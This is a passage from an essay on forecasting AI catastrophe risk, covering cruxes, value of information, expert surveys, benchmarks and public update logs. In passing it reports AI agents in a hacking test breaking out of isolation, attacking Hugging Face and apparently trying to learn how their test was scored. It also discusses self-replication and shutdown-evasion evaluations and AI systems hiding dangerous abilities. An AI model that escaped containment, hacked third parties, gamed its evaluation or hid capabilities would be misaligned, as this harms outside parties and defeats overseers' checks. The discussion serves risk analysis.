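| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates | 20% | 6%, 32.4% | 3% | 0.10%, 0.10% |
| Two major powers officially declare war for at least a year | 11.5% | 40%, 18.9% | 2% | 0.20%, 0.12% |
| The median superforecaster puts the risk at 5% or more | 30% | 28%, 16.7% | 5% | 1%, 0.02% |
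| Superforecasters expect technology able to cause extinction by 2100 | 40% | 25%, 25% | 20% | 0.75%, 0.19% |
| A developer tries to disable its own AI system after it seeks power | 30% | 30%, 17.8% | 5% | 0.20%, 0.12% |

Apart from the question about 2070, the most informative crux for each camp was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably because participants would take a change of mind by people they trust as a sign of important new evidence. That is reasonable for one person, but a crux about the evidence itself avoids the risk that members of a group all wait for each other and ignore evidence that each would have acted on alone.

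Several popular topics mattered little. The median participant on each side would not have changed their estimate at all if American economic growth averaged 4% or more until 2030, or if the government required testing before companies released AI systems. The wording and the ten-minute limit may partly explain this. With only 11 people on each side, the order of most of the sceptics' cruxes was largely noise. When the researchers redrew the sample many times, the sceptics' top crux ranked above each of the others only about three-quarters of the time.

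The best crux for bringing the two camps together was the first in the table. In full, the question was whether, by 31 December 2030, METR (then called ARC Evals) or a similar project would conclude that the most advanced AI models could devise effective strategies for replicating themselves, acquire resources effectively, and avoid deactivation "in the wild".

Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate the effect with two participants, under the aliases Blake and Yael, who were typical of the pairs that disagreed.

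| | Blake, a sceptic | Yael, worried |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate of catastrophe in 2023 | 0.2% | 22.9% |
| Chance that the crux resolves yes | 15% | 31.5% |
| Estimate after yes | 0.22% | 30.5% |
| Estimate after no | 0.196% | 19.4% |

Blake and Yael start 22.7 points apart. A yes would widen the gap to about 30 points, and a no would narrow it to about 19. The researchers combined the pair's probabilities of a yes into a single figure of 22%. Weighted by that figure, the average gap is about 21.7 points, one point less than today. Using a logarithmic measure of disagreement, the researchers report a reduction of 5.35%, the source of the often-quoted "about 5%" of the gap.

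Yael gives a yes a 31.5% chance. Using that figure, she should expect no narrowing of the gap, because by the averaging rule her expected future estimate is the 22.9% she already holds. Blake thinks a yes is less likely, so he expects her estimate to fall to about 21%. Most of the predicted agreement therefore comes from Blake expecting Yael to see nothing alarming and lower her estimate. A yes would multiply the median sceptic's estimate by ten, but that sceptic gave a yes only a 1% chance.

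The same answer could also move worried people's estimates in opposite directions. After a yes, five of the worried participants would have raised their estimates by 5 to 20 points, but another, under the alias Ume, would have dropped from 60% to 3%. Ume reasoned that a dangerous system would hide such abilities, so one that displayed them in a test was probably safe. Readers learn very little from a forecaster who names an event without saying which way it would move her estimate.

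Participants also had to decide what "after a yes" meant. If Congress passes strict AI laws, the laws may reduce the risk, but their passage may also be a sign that something frightening has happened. Most participants seem to have considered everything a yes would imply, and Ines should too. Her 17% is then her estimate for a world where the test has succeeded, including whatever else is likely to be true there, and the test itself would not cause the extra seven points of risk.

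### The evaluators' crux in 2026

The UK AI Security Institute has tested the abilities in the crux separately. Its RepliBench tests, published in 2025, cover obtaining money and computing power, copying a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), setting up on new computers and continuing to run there. The institute concluded that the five models it tested did not pose a credible threat of replicating themselves. They managed many of the separate tasks but struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would keep running. AI systems have improved greatly since then, so this is weak evidence about the systems of late 2026. Success at the separate tasks would not settle the crux, which requires all three abilities and a realistic setting.

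One piece of evidence came from an accident in July 2026, when AI agents taking an OpenAI hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved message board. About 700 joined the attack, and METR thought their main aim was to understand how the test was scored.

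On this evidence, the crux as written has not resolved yes. Breaking into a company is relevant to whether AI systems can acquire resources. But the agents were part of OpenAI's own test, so their large number is not evidence that they had copied themselves. METR's findings about their coordination and motives don't show that they could survive an attempt to shut them down. OpenAI moved to contain them once it realised that they were probably responsible. The question stays open until the end of 2030.

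The incident comes closer to another crux in the table, about a developer that tries to disable its own AI system after it seeks power. The full wording lists hacking on the system's own initiative as an example of seeking power, and requires a system that cost at least $10 million to develop, which OpenAI's leading models surely did. Whether OpenAI's response counts depends on whether "disable or destroy an AI system" includes stopping a group of agents or requires withdrawing the model that runs them. The median sceptic gave this crux a 5% chance, and would have put the probability of AI catastrophe at 0.20% after a yes and 0.12% after a no.

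An estimate can also change before a crux resolves, if the chance of a yes changes. Suppose a sceptic thinks the evaluators' crux has a 1% chance of resolving yes, and would put the probability of catastrophe at 1% after a yes and 0.1% after a no. Her estimate today is then about 0.11%. If the Hugging Face incident persuades her that the chance of a yes is now 30%, her estimate should rise to 0.3 × 1% + 0.7 × 0.1% = 0.37%. If she stays at 0.11%, she should explain why the incident didn't make a yes more likely, or why her estimate after a yes would now be lower.

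Readers can't check whether any particular participant has made such a change, because Rosenberg and colleagues published the estimates under aliases and participant numbers. This protected people who spoke frankly, but it also means that nobody can ask "Blake" or "Yael" to account for a forecast in public. Participants stated precisely what would change their minds, but there is no public record of whether their minds have changed. The Forecasting Research Institute could create one by asking all 22 again.

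### Paying for arguments that move the number

An estimate can change because of new arguments as well as new events. In September 2022 the Future Fund, a charitable fund financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, announced an AI Worldview Prize of up to $1.5 million for arguments that changed its published probabilities. The fund estimated a 15% chance that, if people developed human-level AI, humanity would lose control of it, with catastrophic results. An entrant who persuaded the fund to move that figure below 7% or above 35% would win $500,000, and one who moved it below 3% or above 75% would win $1.5 million. FTX collapsed that November, the fund's staff resigned, and the competition never ran as planned. Open Philanthropy held a smaller essay contest on similar questions in 2023.

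By setting thresholds, the fund told critics how far they had to move its estimate, which few people who publish a catastrophe probability do. The averaging rule applies to the thresholds too. At 15%, the fund should have put the chance of its estimate ever reaching 35% at no more than about 43%, because 15 divided by 35 is about 0.43. However, the fund itself would have judged whether its estimate had moved, so an outsider could not have shown that it had wrongly refused a prize. The prize also rewarded persuasion rather than accuracy. An essay showing that 15% was about right would not have moved the estimate past any threshold, though it might have been worth as much to the fund as one that did.

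### Ways a stated crux can fail

Criteria can be too loose to settle anything. Some sceptics in the 2023 study gave the evaluators' crux a fairly high chance because they thought a model might meet it in an underwhelming way, or because safety organisations have an incentive to announce such a result. "Avoid deactivation" could mean renting computers from several companies so that copies keep running if one account is closed, or it could mean breaking into a guarded data centre and staying there, which is much harder. Each reader tends to assume the version she already expects. A worried forecaster imagines a yes as an AI system that defies governments, and a sceptic imagines a technicality, so their estimates after a yes are conditional on different events. Ines's crux reduces this ambiguity by naming the testers and requiring a copy to survive for a week.

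Tight criteria have the opposite weakness, since something important can happen without meeting them. The Hugging Face break-in would not have met Ines's crux either, because no published test showed a copy surviving a week of attempts to shut it down. She can account for such events by updating her 30% probability of a yes. If a near miss raised that to 60%, her estimate would become 0.6 × 17% + 0.4 × 7% = 13%, without any change to the criteria.

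Some people let evidence count in only one direction. Carlsmith recalls a worried researcher who said he would accept "empirical arguments for concern, but only a priori arguments for comfort". Someone who treats every AI accident as proof of danger, and every quiet year as proof that the danger is hidden, breaks the averaging rule. A sceptic breaks it too if he would take a quiet year as reassurance but dismiss any accident as a mistake by the people running the system. Asking forecasters for their estimate after a no, as well as after a yes, exposes both errors. A quiet year may be only weak evidence of safety, because dangerous systems might behave well until they are powerful enough not to need to. But then the absence of a warning can't add to a forecaster's worry either, unless she had expected a warning in the futures that turn out well.

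People also change their criteria once they know the result. A sceptic may say that a machine able to write good software would worry him, then decide when one appears that writing software never required much intelligence. Such a revision is sometimes right. Carlsmith gives the example of chess, which turned out to be weaker evidence about AI than people had supposed. He also suspects that people discount a feared development when it arrives because their own lives still feel ordinary.

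An outsider can tell an honest correction from an excuse more easily if the forecaster published her numbers first. Suppose METR reports in 2028 that an AI system has passed Ines's test, and she decides that the test was much easier than she had thought. She can keep her estimate at 10%, but she has to say that her 17% was a mistake and explain what she had misjudged. If she finds a flaw in the wording before anyone knows the result, she should publish a dated new version beside the old one. Once the result is known, she should answer the question she originally asked, even if she then argues that it was a poor one.

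## Linking the estimate to forecasts that resolve sooner

Ines's crux, whether an AI system will survive a week of attempts to shut it down, will resolve by the end of 2028, more than twenty years before her deadline. Her readers would have learned almost nothing about the 10% from most other questions with early answers, and she can identify those uninformative questions before anybody knows the answers.

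### What a near question is worth

The value of information of a crux is how much uncertainty about the larger question a forecaster expects its answer to remove. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, which comes in units called bits. For a yes-or-no question with probability *p*, the formula is:

H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, the most a yes-or-no question can have, and a certainty has an entropy of zero. Ines's 10% has an entropy of 0.469 bits. If her crux resolves yes, she moves to 17%, or 0.658 bits. If it resolves no, she moves to 7%, or 0.366 bits. She gives a yes a 30% chance, so her expected entropy afterward is 0.3 × 0.658 + 0.7 × 0.366 = 0.453 bits. The crux's value is the expected reduction in entropy, 0.469 − 0.453, or about 0.016 bits.

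A yes would make Ines less certain than she is now, because 17% is closer to even odds than 10%. A no would make her more certain and is more likely, so on average her uncertainty falls.

Learning whether the catastrophe will happen would remove all 0.469 bits of her uncertainty, so the crux gives her about 3% as much information as the final answer would. Few questions that resolve within two years give more. Even ten questions as good as this one would probably remove no more than a third of it.

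The percentage is more useful than the number of bits for comparing people. Ines's rival puts the risk at 0.1%, which leaves only 0.011 bits of uncertainty. Even learning the final answer would remove fewer bits for the rival than one crux does for Ines.

Here is how her crux compares with two other events that might happen by the end of 2028.

| Event | Chance of yes | Estimate after yes | Estimate after no | Value in bits | Share of the maximum |
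|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI system passes the escape test | 30% | 17% | 7% | 0.016 | 3.3% |
| An AI system seizes a country's nuclear missiles | 0.1% | 60% | 9.95% | 0.0011 | 0.2% |
| A new AI model beats today's record on a mathematics test | 95% | 10.1% | 8.1% | 0.0002 | 0.03% |

If an AI system seized the missiles, Ines would multiply her estimate by six. But the missile question is worth only a fourteenth as much as the escape test, because she will almost certainly learn that no seizure happened, which would lower her estimate only from 10% to 9.95%. By her figures, the seizure happens by 2028 in fewer than one in a hundred of the futures that end in catastrophe, while a successful escape test happens in about half of them. The question about the mathematics record is nearly worthless because she is almost sure the answer will be yes, and a yes would barely change her estimate.

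Entropy does not reflect what anyone will do with the answer. A regulator who would adopt a safety measure at any risk above 2% would adopt it at both 7% and 17%, so the escape test would not affect that decision. If the threshold were 12%, the test would determine the decision. A forecaster who hopes to influence a particular policy should therefore prefer questions whose answers could move her estimate across that policy's threshold, even if other questions score better in bits.

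### Asking experts which questions matter

Between May 2022 and October 2023, McCaslin and colleagues interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, for about an hour each, to find good near-term questions. Each interviewee gave a probability that AI would cause extinction by 2100, then named an event that would greatly raise that estimate and was at least 10% likely by a date such as 2030. The interviewer then asked them to suppose that this event had happened and to name another for a later date, and then a third. The result is a conditional tree, a diagram in which each branch shows how an event would change the final estimate. Interviewees could win $1,000 if their ideas led to one of the most valuable questions.

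The ideas were usually too vague to resolve, so question writers turned them into 75 questions with written criteria. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each one. McCaslin et al. used these quick judgments, along with some from colleagues standing in for worried experts, to choose a shorter list. The superforecasters spent about twenty minutes on each question on that list, estimating the probability of a yes and the probability of extinction given a yes, which is enough to calculate the value of information. All eight were sceptics, and their estimates of the probability of extinction averaged 0.25%.

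For comparison, they did the same with ten of the most popular AI questions on Metaculus and Manifold Markets, two websites where the public makes forecasts. The table shows the five best questions from the interviews and two of the popular ones.

| Question | Deadline | Average chance of yes | Share of the maximum value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people, and experts judge that the world's response has not noticeably cut the risk of a repeat | 2050 | 6% | 6.34% |
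| AI systems shut many people out of their money, elections, housing, jobs or the internet, or restrict their movement | 2030 | 16% | 3.55% |
| Revenue from deep learning, the technique behind today's AI, doubles every two years | 2030 | 33% | 1.68% |
| Developers try to disable an expensive AI system after it seeks power | 2050 | 38% | 1.59% |
| Experts judge that a pathogen able to threaten human extinction will become feasible and cheap | 2030 | 39% | 1.37% |
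| *Popular:* an AI system passes a Turing test set up for a famous bet | 2030 | 43% | 0.27% |
| *Popular:* machines match human intelligence | 2040 | 53% | 0.14% |

Nine of the 13 interview questions that went through the longer survey were more informative than all ten popular ones. Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = .025, so chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in forty). Among questions with later deadlines they were eleven times as informative, but that gap could more easily be due to chance (p = .10).

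The popular questions were reasonable, since people care about the arrival of human-level AI for its own sake. But these superforecasters expected to learn little about extinction from it, presumably because they doubted that such machines would kill everyone. Nearly half of the topic labels that the researchers gave to AI questions on the two sites were for AI's abilities or investment in it. Only 7% were for harm done by AI, compared with 20% in the interview set.

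The scores for individual questions are fragile. The second question in the table gets most of its 3.55% score from one person, who gave the event a 0.5% chance but said it would raise their estimate of extinction a hundredfold, from 0.1% to 10%. These figures imply that half of their extinction risk comes from cases where the event happens, so the question scored 25% of the maximum value for them. A question about such an unlikely event would be worth little to Ines. The other seven people's scores averaged only about 0.5%. Without that one person's answer, the average for the interview questions to 2030 would drop from about 1.2% to 0.8%, which is still more than six times the average for the popular ones. McCaslin and colleagues found no statistically significant differences between individual questions, and they warn readers not to put much weight on the rankings.

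A separate group of 11 worried experts, who put the risk of extinction at 17% on average, also judged some of the questions. The question they rated highest, at 14.7% of the maximum, was whether nobody will have built a highly capable, aligned AI system by 2070. Questions that resolve between 2040 and 2070 averaged 5.9% of the maximum, significantly more than the 0.63% for those that resolve by 2030 (p = .043). Ines should expect the same trade-off, because the most informative questions about a catastrophe tend to resolve late, when the answers are less useful.

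Seven of the superforecasters later considered four of the top questions together. Their average estimate of the probability of extinction would be about eleven times as high if all four events happened, and about a third of its current level if none did. In the seven to ten months between the two surveys, two of the seven had roughly quadrupled their estimates, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that events in between, or thinking through the combinations, may have caused this. Either way, a short list of cruxes covers only some of what changes people's minds.

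The method takes a lot of work: more than 20 interviews and a team of question writers. Experts who were happy to talk for an hour were also much less willing to spend more time judging questions. McCaslin and colleagues recommend the method for important, well-funded topics and suggest writing only one or two questions per interview. Someone in Ines's position can avoid this work by starting from their published list. They have also put four of the most informative questions on Metaculus, where anyone can forecast them.

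### Whether AI models can find the questions

McCaslin and colleagues hoped that language models might do some of this work more cheaply. *CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models do it, using 293 questions with known answers from Polymarket, a site where people bet on events such as elections and wars. The price of a bet serves as the crowd's probability. For each question, Dai and colleagues picked a 30-day period at random and gave eight models up to ten news articles from before that period. Each model had to propose one crux that would resolve within the period. The researchers then measured how far the price moved between the day before the crux resolved and the day after.

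The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 0.016 bits per crux, which happens to equal the value of Ines's crux. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview averaged 0.014 and GPT-5.4 0.013. Picking a moment at random would have scored 0.007, since prices move a little all the time. The other five models did not clearly beat that. Picking the moment of the largest price movement in hindsight would have scored 0.129, eight times the best model's score. Nobody could reach that in practice, because some of the largest movements come from unforeseeable events.

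Scores rose with the models' general ability, so newer models may do better. Dai and colleagues could not fairly test models that might have learned the outcomes in training. For now, models seem useful for drafting a long list of candidate questions but not for choosing between them.

The benchmark is also evidence that answers to cruxes with a high value of information improve forecasts. When Dai and colleagues told other models the answers to Claude Opus 4.6's cruxes, those models' Brier score on the final questions improved from 0.198 to 0.176. They also checked the averaging rule, which Ines used to make her four numbers agree. Across 2,088 cases, the price after a crux resolved was on average almost exactly the price before it, so bettors as a group did not predictably overreact or underreact. Ines is trying to meet the same standard on her own.

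### A series of smaller harms

Ines can also forecast much smaller events of the same kind as her catastrophe. An AI accident that kills fifty people, for example, is far more likely and may well happen within a few years.

In the ninth wave of its LEAP survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the probability that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert gave 62%, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%. The experts and superforecasters mostly expected it to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, followed by military systems.

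The institute also asked when the event would happen, assuming it did. Both groups gave a 50% chance that it would be by 2035 and a 25% chance that it would be by 2031. If we treat the medians as one person's views, multiplying by the experts' 62% probability of the event gives an unconditional chance of 31% by 2035 and about 16% by 2031, so a headline saying that experts see a 50% chance of a major AI disaster by 2035 would be wrong.

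The superforecasters thought this event slightly more likely than the experts did, but in the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave extinction from AI about an eighth of the probability that experts did. Although the panels and questions differ, the comparison suggests that the two groups disagree mainly about whether a small disaster could grow into an enormous one, which a forecast of the small disaster can't settle.

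For this reason Ines should forecast several sizes of harm. Suppose she and her rival each give one probability that a single event caused by AI will kill at least 1,000 people by the end of 2035, and another that such an event will kill at least a million. The table shows how a reader who first found them equally credible should judge them afterwards.

| Deaths in one event by the end of 2035 | Ines | Rival | If it happens | If it doesn't |
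|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1,000 | 30% | 20% | 60 to 40 for Ines | 53 to 47 for the rival |
| At least 1 million | 5% | 0.1% | 98 to 2 for Ines | 51 to 49 for the rival |

The smaller event is more likely to happen, but Ines and her rival give it nearly the same probability, so its outcome would be weak evidence about which of them to trust. The larger event would be nearly decisive evidence if it happened, but even Ines expects that it won't. Nine uneventful years would favor the rival only slightly.

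A longer series of forecasts, with many forecasters and several deadlines, would be more informative. But researchers still couldn't use it to work out how to estimate the frequency of huge AI accidents from the frequency of small ones, as astronomers can for asteroid impacts, because small and large AI disasters might have different causes.

A small disaster could also lower the risk of a large one by prompting governments to impose protective rules. The best question in the conditional trees study allows for this, because it requires both that a million people die and that experts judge the world's response not to have helped. Ines should similarly say whether harm of each size would raise or lower her 10%.

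### How the criteria decide the answer

On 12 June 2026, two days after LEAP's survey closed, the US government suspended all foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. LEAP had asked experts when the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 25% chance by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. The suspension may already have been such a restriction.

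The Forecasting Research Institute ruled that the directive did not count, because the question was about the initial public release of a system and Anthropic had already released both models. The ruling follows the wording, but whether the wording was right depends on what a forecaster wanted to learn. If her low estimate rests on a belief that governments will step in when AI becomes dangerous, the directive is evidence for it, even though the question remains open. If she thinks governments have to stop a dangerous system before anyone uses it, an order issued after release is not reassuring. She should decide which of these beliefs her estimate depends on before writing the criteria.

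CruxBench contains two almost identical questions with very different values. After thieves stole jewels from the Louvre, people on Polymarket bet on whether any would be returned by the end of the year. One model proposed asking whether the French police would identify or arrest a suspect, and another asked whether a suspect would be arrested and charged. The police arrested two people on 25 October, and the price moved by 0.135 bits. Formal charges followed four days later, when bettors had already taken in the news, and the price moved by only 0.002 bits. Dai and colleagues conclude that a question's criteria must capture the moment at which people learn something, as well as the right event.

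Two criteria that combine deaths and money can classify the same event differently. LEAP's threshold is 50 deaths or $100 billion. *Probability of AI-Caused Disaster*, a post on LessWrong, discusses a Manifold question that sets the threshold at $1 billion in damage and counts each death as $10 million. An accident that killed 60 people and did little other damage would meet LEAP's threshold but come to only about $600 million on Manifold. A cyberattack that cost $5 billion and killed nobody would meet Manifold's threshold but not LEAP's. Someone could describe a forecast on either question as the chance of an AI disaster.

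This may partly explain why panels that sound alike give such different numbers. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported that the experts surveyed by MIT see a one-in-five chance, within five years, of AI gaining dangerous weapons capabilities or causing mass harm that could kill millions. LEAP's experts imply only about a 16% chance of any AI event that kills 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by 2031, though such an event should be much more likely. MIT's experts assumed no new safeguards and could count damage without deaths, but those differences probably don't fully explain the gap, since LEAP's question also counted events costing $100 billion. One of the panels is probably badly wrong, and it should be easier to tell which by 2031.

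Some questions have no natural resolution criteria. Nobody can look up whether AI progress by 2030 was "rapid", so LEAP asked its panel to predict what percentage of its members in 2030 will choose the rapid scenario as the best description of events. That prediction can be scored, but *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* points out that it is not the probability of rapid progress. Suppose a forecaster gives rapid progress a 10% chance, and expects 90% of members to choose that scenario if it happens and 10% to choose it if it doesn't. She should answer 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 10% = 18%. The LEAP team corrected its report to describe the question accurately, but maintained that the main findings were unaffected.

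### Whether short-range accuracy carries over

If Ines does well on her near-term questions, people will be tempted to trust her 10% estimate more. Sarma and colleagues recommend formalizing this by holding frequent tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months away and giving forecasters who do well more weight on longer-range questions. A US intelligence agency's tournament from 2011 to 2015 showed that such tracking can identify people who consistently beat the rest, at least on questions about world politics with early deadlines.

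The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which produced the median extinction forecasts given earlier, can test whether skill at short-range forecasting carries over to longer-range questions. Its 169 participants included experts on AI, nuclear war and pandemics. They typically spent dozens of hours forecasting, and the organisers promised prizes for accuracy on questions that would resolve in 2024 and 2030. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which weighs the benefits of research against its dangers, calls the tournament's forecasts the gold standard for estimating the risk of biological catastrophes.

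By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts had done about equally well overall. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The institute's article about the results, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, gives the probabilities each group had assigned to what happened.

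| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Best AI score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Best AI score on MMLU, an exam covering many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Best AI score on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

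Sarma and colleagues describe a similar mistake in an earlier exercise, from 2021 to 2023, in which the researcher Jacob Steinhardt found that AI experts and superforecasters had both underestimated progress on tests including MATH. Both groups had considered the actual results very unlikely.

The four results in the table do not show that the experts are also right about extinction. If the results were independent, they would favour the experts' view of AI progress over the superforecasters' by about 65 to 1. But the rapid improvement of language models is probably behind all four, so the real ratio is likely to be much closer to the 2 to 1 or 4 to 1 that each result gives by itself. Faster progress is also only part of the case for catastrophe. Ines's total depends less on whether advanced AI arrives by 2045 than on what happens afterwards, and the sceptics in FRI's adversarial collaboration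 already expected very capable AI this century.

The forecasters overestimated progress on cheap hydrogen and on machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, so they were not simply biased against technology either. The superforecasters expected such machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes in 2024 and the experts expected 0.6 million, but the machines captured only 0.01 million.

The Forecasting Research Institute also compared each participant's accuracy on the resolved questions with their estimates of long-run risks. It found correlations close to zero, so participants' accuracy in this tournament doesn't help settle the argument about AI.

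Forecasting skill may still help with long-range judgment despite this finding. A modest link could easily have gone undetected, because most participants had similar records and 38 questions are too few to separate people whose skill differs only a little. More questions will resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed that human-level AI exists, which the experts gave a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%.

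A forecaster who always predicts no change will also do fairly well in most years on questions that resolve soon, but will never predict a disaster that has not happened before. Individual forecasters in the tournament failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting that nothing would change and the other that current trends would continue. Those rules did well because most of the unlikely events did not happen and most trends persisted.

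### The link that nobody scores

Ines's crux involves four numbers, and by the end of 2028 outsiders will be able to score only the 30% chance of a yes. They will also see whether she keeps her promise to move to 17% or 7%, but not whether the new estimate is right. A forecaster could predict every near-term event perfectly and still be wrong about what those events mean for the risk of catastrophe.

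Value of information can't expose this error, because it is calculated from the forecaster's own figures. If Ines claimed that a yes would raise her estimate to 25% rather than 17%, the averaging rule would put her estimate after a no at 3.6%. The value of her crux would then rise from 0.016 to 0.070 bits, although the question would be no more informative. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge there is little evidence that people are good at conditional forecasts. Their superforecasters, who forecast for a living or nearly so, at first often gave answers that contradicted each other.

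One partial remedy is to test the method on questions that resolve quickly. CruxBench does this with Polymarket, and the Forecasting Research Institute has tested conditional trees on baseball games. If the links people state between early events and final results prove accurate in several fields, that is some reason to trust similar links about AI. The evidence would be weak, though, because baseball forecasters can learn from thousands of past games and forecasters of AI catastrophe have no comparable record.

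Ines could also attach her crux to an intermediate event and not only to the catastrophe. For example, she could publish a pair of forecasts:

> If the escape test succeeds by the end of 2028, I give a 25% chance that by the end of 2035 an AI system will stay out of its operators' control for more than a month. If it doesn't, I give 8%.

Metaculus calls this a conditional pair. Only the forecast for the branch that comes true gets a score, so by 2036 readers could grade either her 25% or her 8%. One score would mean little, but if a hundred forecasters published such pairs, readers could see whether the ones who expected the test to matter did better than the ones who didn't. Readers could then score one more link, but they still couldn't score the last one, from an AI system out of control to the deaths of a tenth of humanity, which affects Ines's total most.

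For that link Ines could use reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting another group's estimates. The 2022 tournament used a version of it, paying participants partly for how well they guessed their peers' forecasts. Here, an organiser could recruit two panels that have no contact with each other, and ask each member to predict the other panel's median answer to the question "If an AI system has been out of control for a month, how likely is it to kill a tenth of humanity?" The organiser could score the predictions within days. A panel member who doesn't know what the other panel will say does best by working out what careful people would conclude from the evidence, which is the judgment Ines wants.

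Narayanan and Kapoor object that forecasters would copy the tournament's published medians. This matters less for a new conditional question, which has no median to copy until somebody publishes the first results. Their worry about shared bias is harder to answer, because two panels of researchers who already fear AI would predict each other very well and might both be wrong. The organiser could mix worried people and sceptics in both panels, so that no member could score well by repeating their friends' views. If Ines's 30% for this step turned out to be three times the median of such panels, she could keep it, but she should explain to her readers what she thinks the others have missed.

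## Keeping a dated public log of changes

Ines has promised to change her estimate to 17% or 7%, depending on the escape test, and has forecast what it will be at the end of 2028. Nobody can hold her to the promise or check the forecast without a record of what she said in 2026. An update log is a dated public record of each estimate, each change and the reason for it.

### What an entry should contain

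Each entry needs a date, the exact question, the old and new probabilities, and the evidence behind the change. It should also separate the part of the change due to new evidence from the part due to rethinking, and note any change to the definition of the event.

The table gives two entries that Ines might write. She would write the first after a reader convinces her that people also care about wars her question leaves out, in which an AI error is one of several causes. She would write the second after METR reports a successful escape test.

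| | 30 June 2027 | 14 September 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Question | AI directly kills more than 10% of people within a five-year period ending by 31 December 2050 | The same |
| Old figure | 10% | 10% |
| New figure | 10% | 17% |
| Evidence | None | METR's report that an AI system kept a copy of itself running through a week of attempts to shut it down |
| Change due to evidence | None | Up 7 points |
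| Change due to rethinking | None | None |
| Steps | No change | Loss of control from 40% to 55%, mass deaths after it from 30% to 40% |
| Definition | No change, but a second, wider question now also counts wars in which an AI error was one cause among several: 12% | No change |

If Ines had replaced her old question with the wider one in 2027 and published 12%, readers would have thought she had become more worried. She kept the old question open and added the wider one beside it, which shows that her level of worry hasn't risen.

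In the second entry, the new steps multiply to 0.7 × 0.55 × 0.4 = 15.4%, and her 1.6% for other routes brings the total to 17%. She raised the figure for mass deaths because a system that can survive a week of shutdown attempts would also be harder to stop once it started doing harm. A critic can accept the change to one step and dispute the other.

Suppose she had gone to 20% instead, because writing the entry made her realise that her 30% for mass deaths had always been too low. She should then log seven points as evidence and three as rethinking. Her 10% may have been a sensible estimate in 2026 if only new evidence changed it, but if rethinking changed it, the estimate was already too low when she made decisions based on it. A rough split is better than none. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* gave one in a sentence when he withdrew a description of his own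 views that he had just posted, attributing the change mostly to "thinking more carefully about what my views should be".

### A live log of arrival dates

The AI Futures Project, a research group run by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, is known for *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario of how AI might progress over the next few years. The group keeps an unusually full public log of when its members expect AI to reach certain abilities, but the log doesn't record how likely they think a catastrophe is.

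AI Futures Project reconstructed the early part of its log from old statements. Its *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists the median dates that Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland have given for artificial general intelligence (AGI), the dates by which each thought it had an even chance of arriving. Kokotajlo's median was about 2070 in 2018, 2030 in late 2020 and 2027 from the end of 2022, but by January 2026 it was the end of 2030. Lifland's went from 2060 in 2021 to 2031 in April 2025, and then to 2035.

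The reconstruction has gaps that a log kept at the time would have avoided. Lifland's median moved from 2050 to 2038 between July 2022 and January 2024, and he writes that he forgets exactly why. He also forgets why it moved another three years closer by mid-2024. Kokotajlo's entry for November 2020 comes from a remark about the "point of no return", which may not be the same event as the arrival of AGI. His 2018 entry is inferred from a 30% forecast he made on Metaculus, which suggests that a forecasting site is a good place to keep a log.

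The 2026 updates are more precise. In the table, an "automated coder" is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A "superhuman AI researcher" is roughly an AI good enough that a company would rather rely only on AI researchers than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

| Date in 2026 | Change in the forecast | Main reasons given |
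|---|---|---|
| 2 April | Median for the automated coder: Kokotajlo's from late 2029 to mid-2028, Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030 | New models, a new version of METR's tests, faster estimated progress, a lower bar |
| 16 August | Slightly sooner | Two new forecasting methods |
| 10 November | Superhuman AI researcher now likely in 2027. Kokotajlo had given an even chance of one before 2029, and Lifland's median had been about 2030 | METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic is progressing |

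In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), Kokotajlo and Lifland explain which figures they changed. METR measures the length of tasks AI can complete by how long they would take a skilled person. Kokotajlo and Lifland had thought this length doubled every 5.5 months, but Kokotajlo changed his estimate to 4 months and Lifland to 4.5. Kokotajlo had also thought an automated coder would have to manage three-year tasks, but he cut this to one year because the model Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

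The test results for new models are evidence, while further analysis of old data is rethinking. Kokotajlo's lower bar for an automated coder is a mixture of the two, since a new model led him to change his mind about what one requires. The post doesn't divide the shift of about a year and a half among these reasons, so readers can't see how much each one mattered to him, though they can enter their own values in the project's online model to see how much each one matters there.

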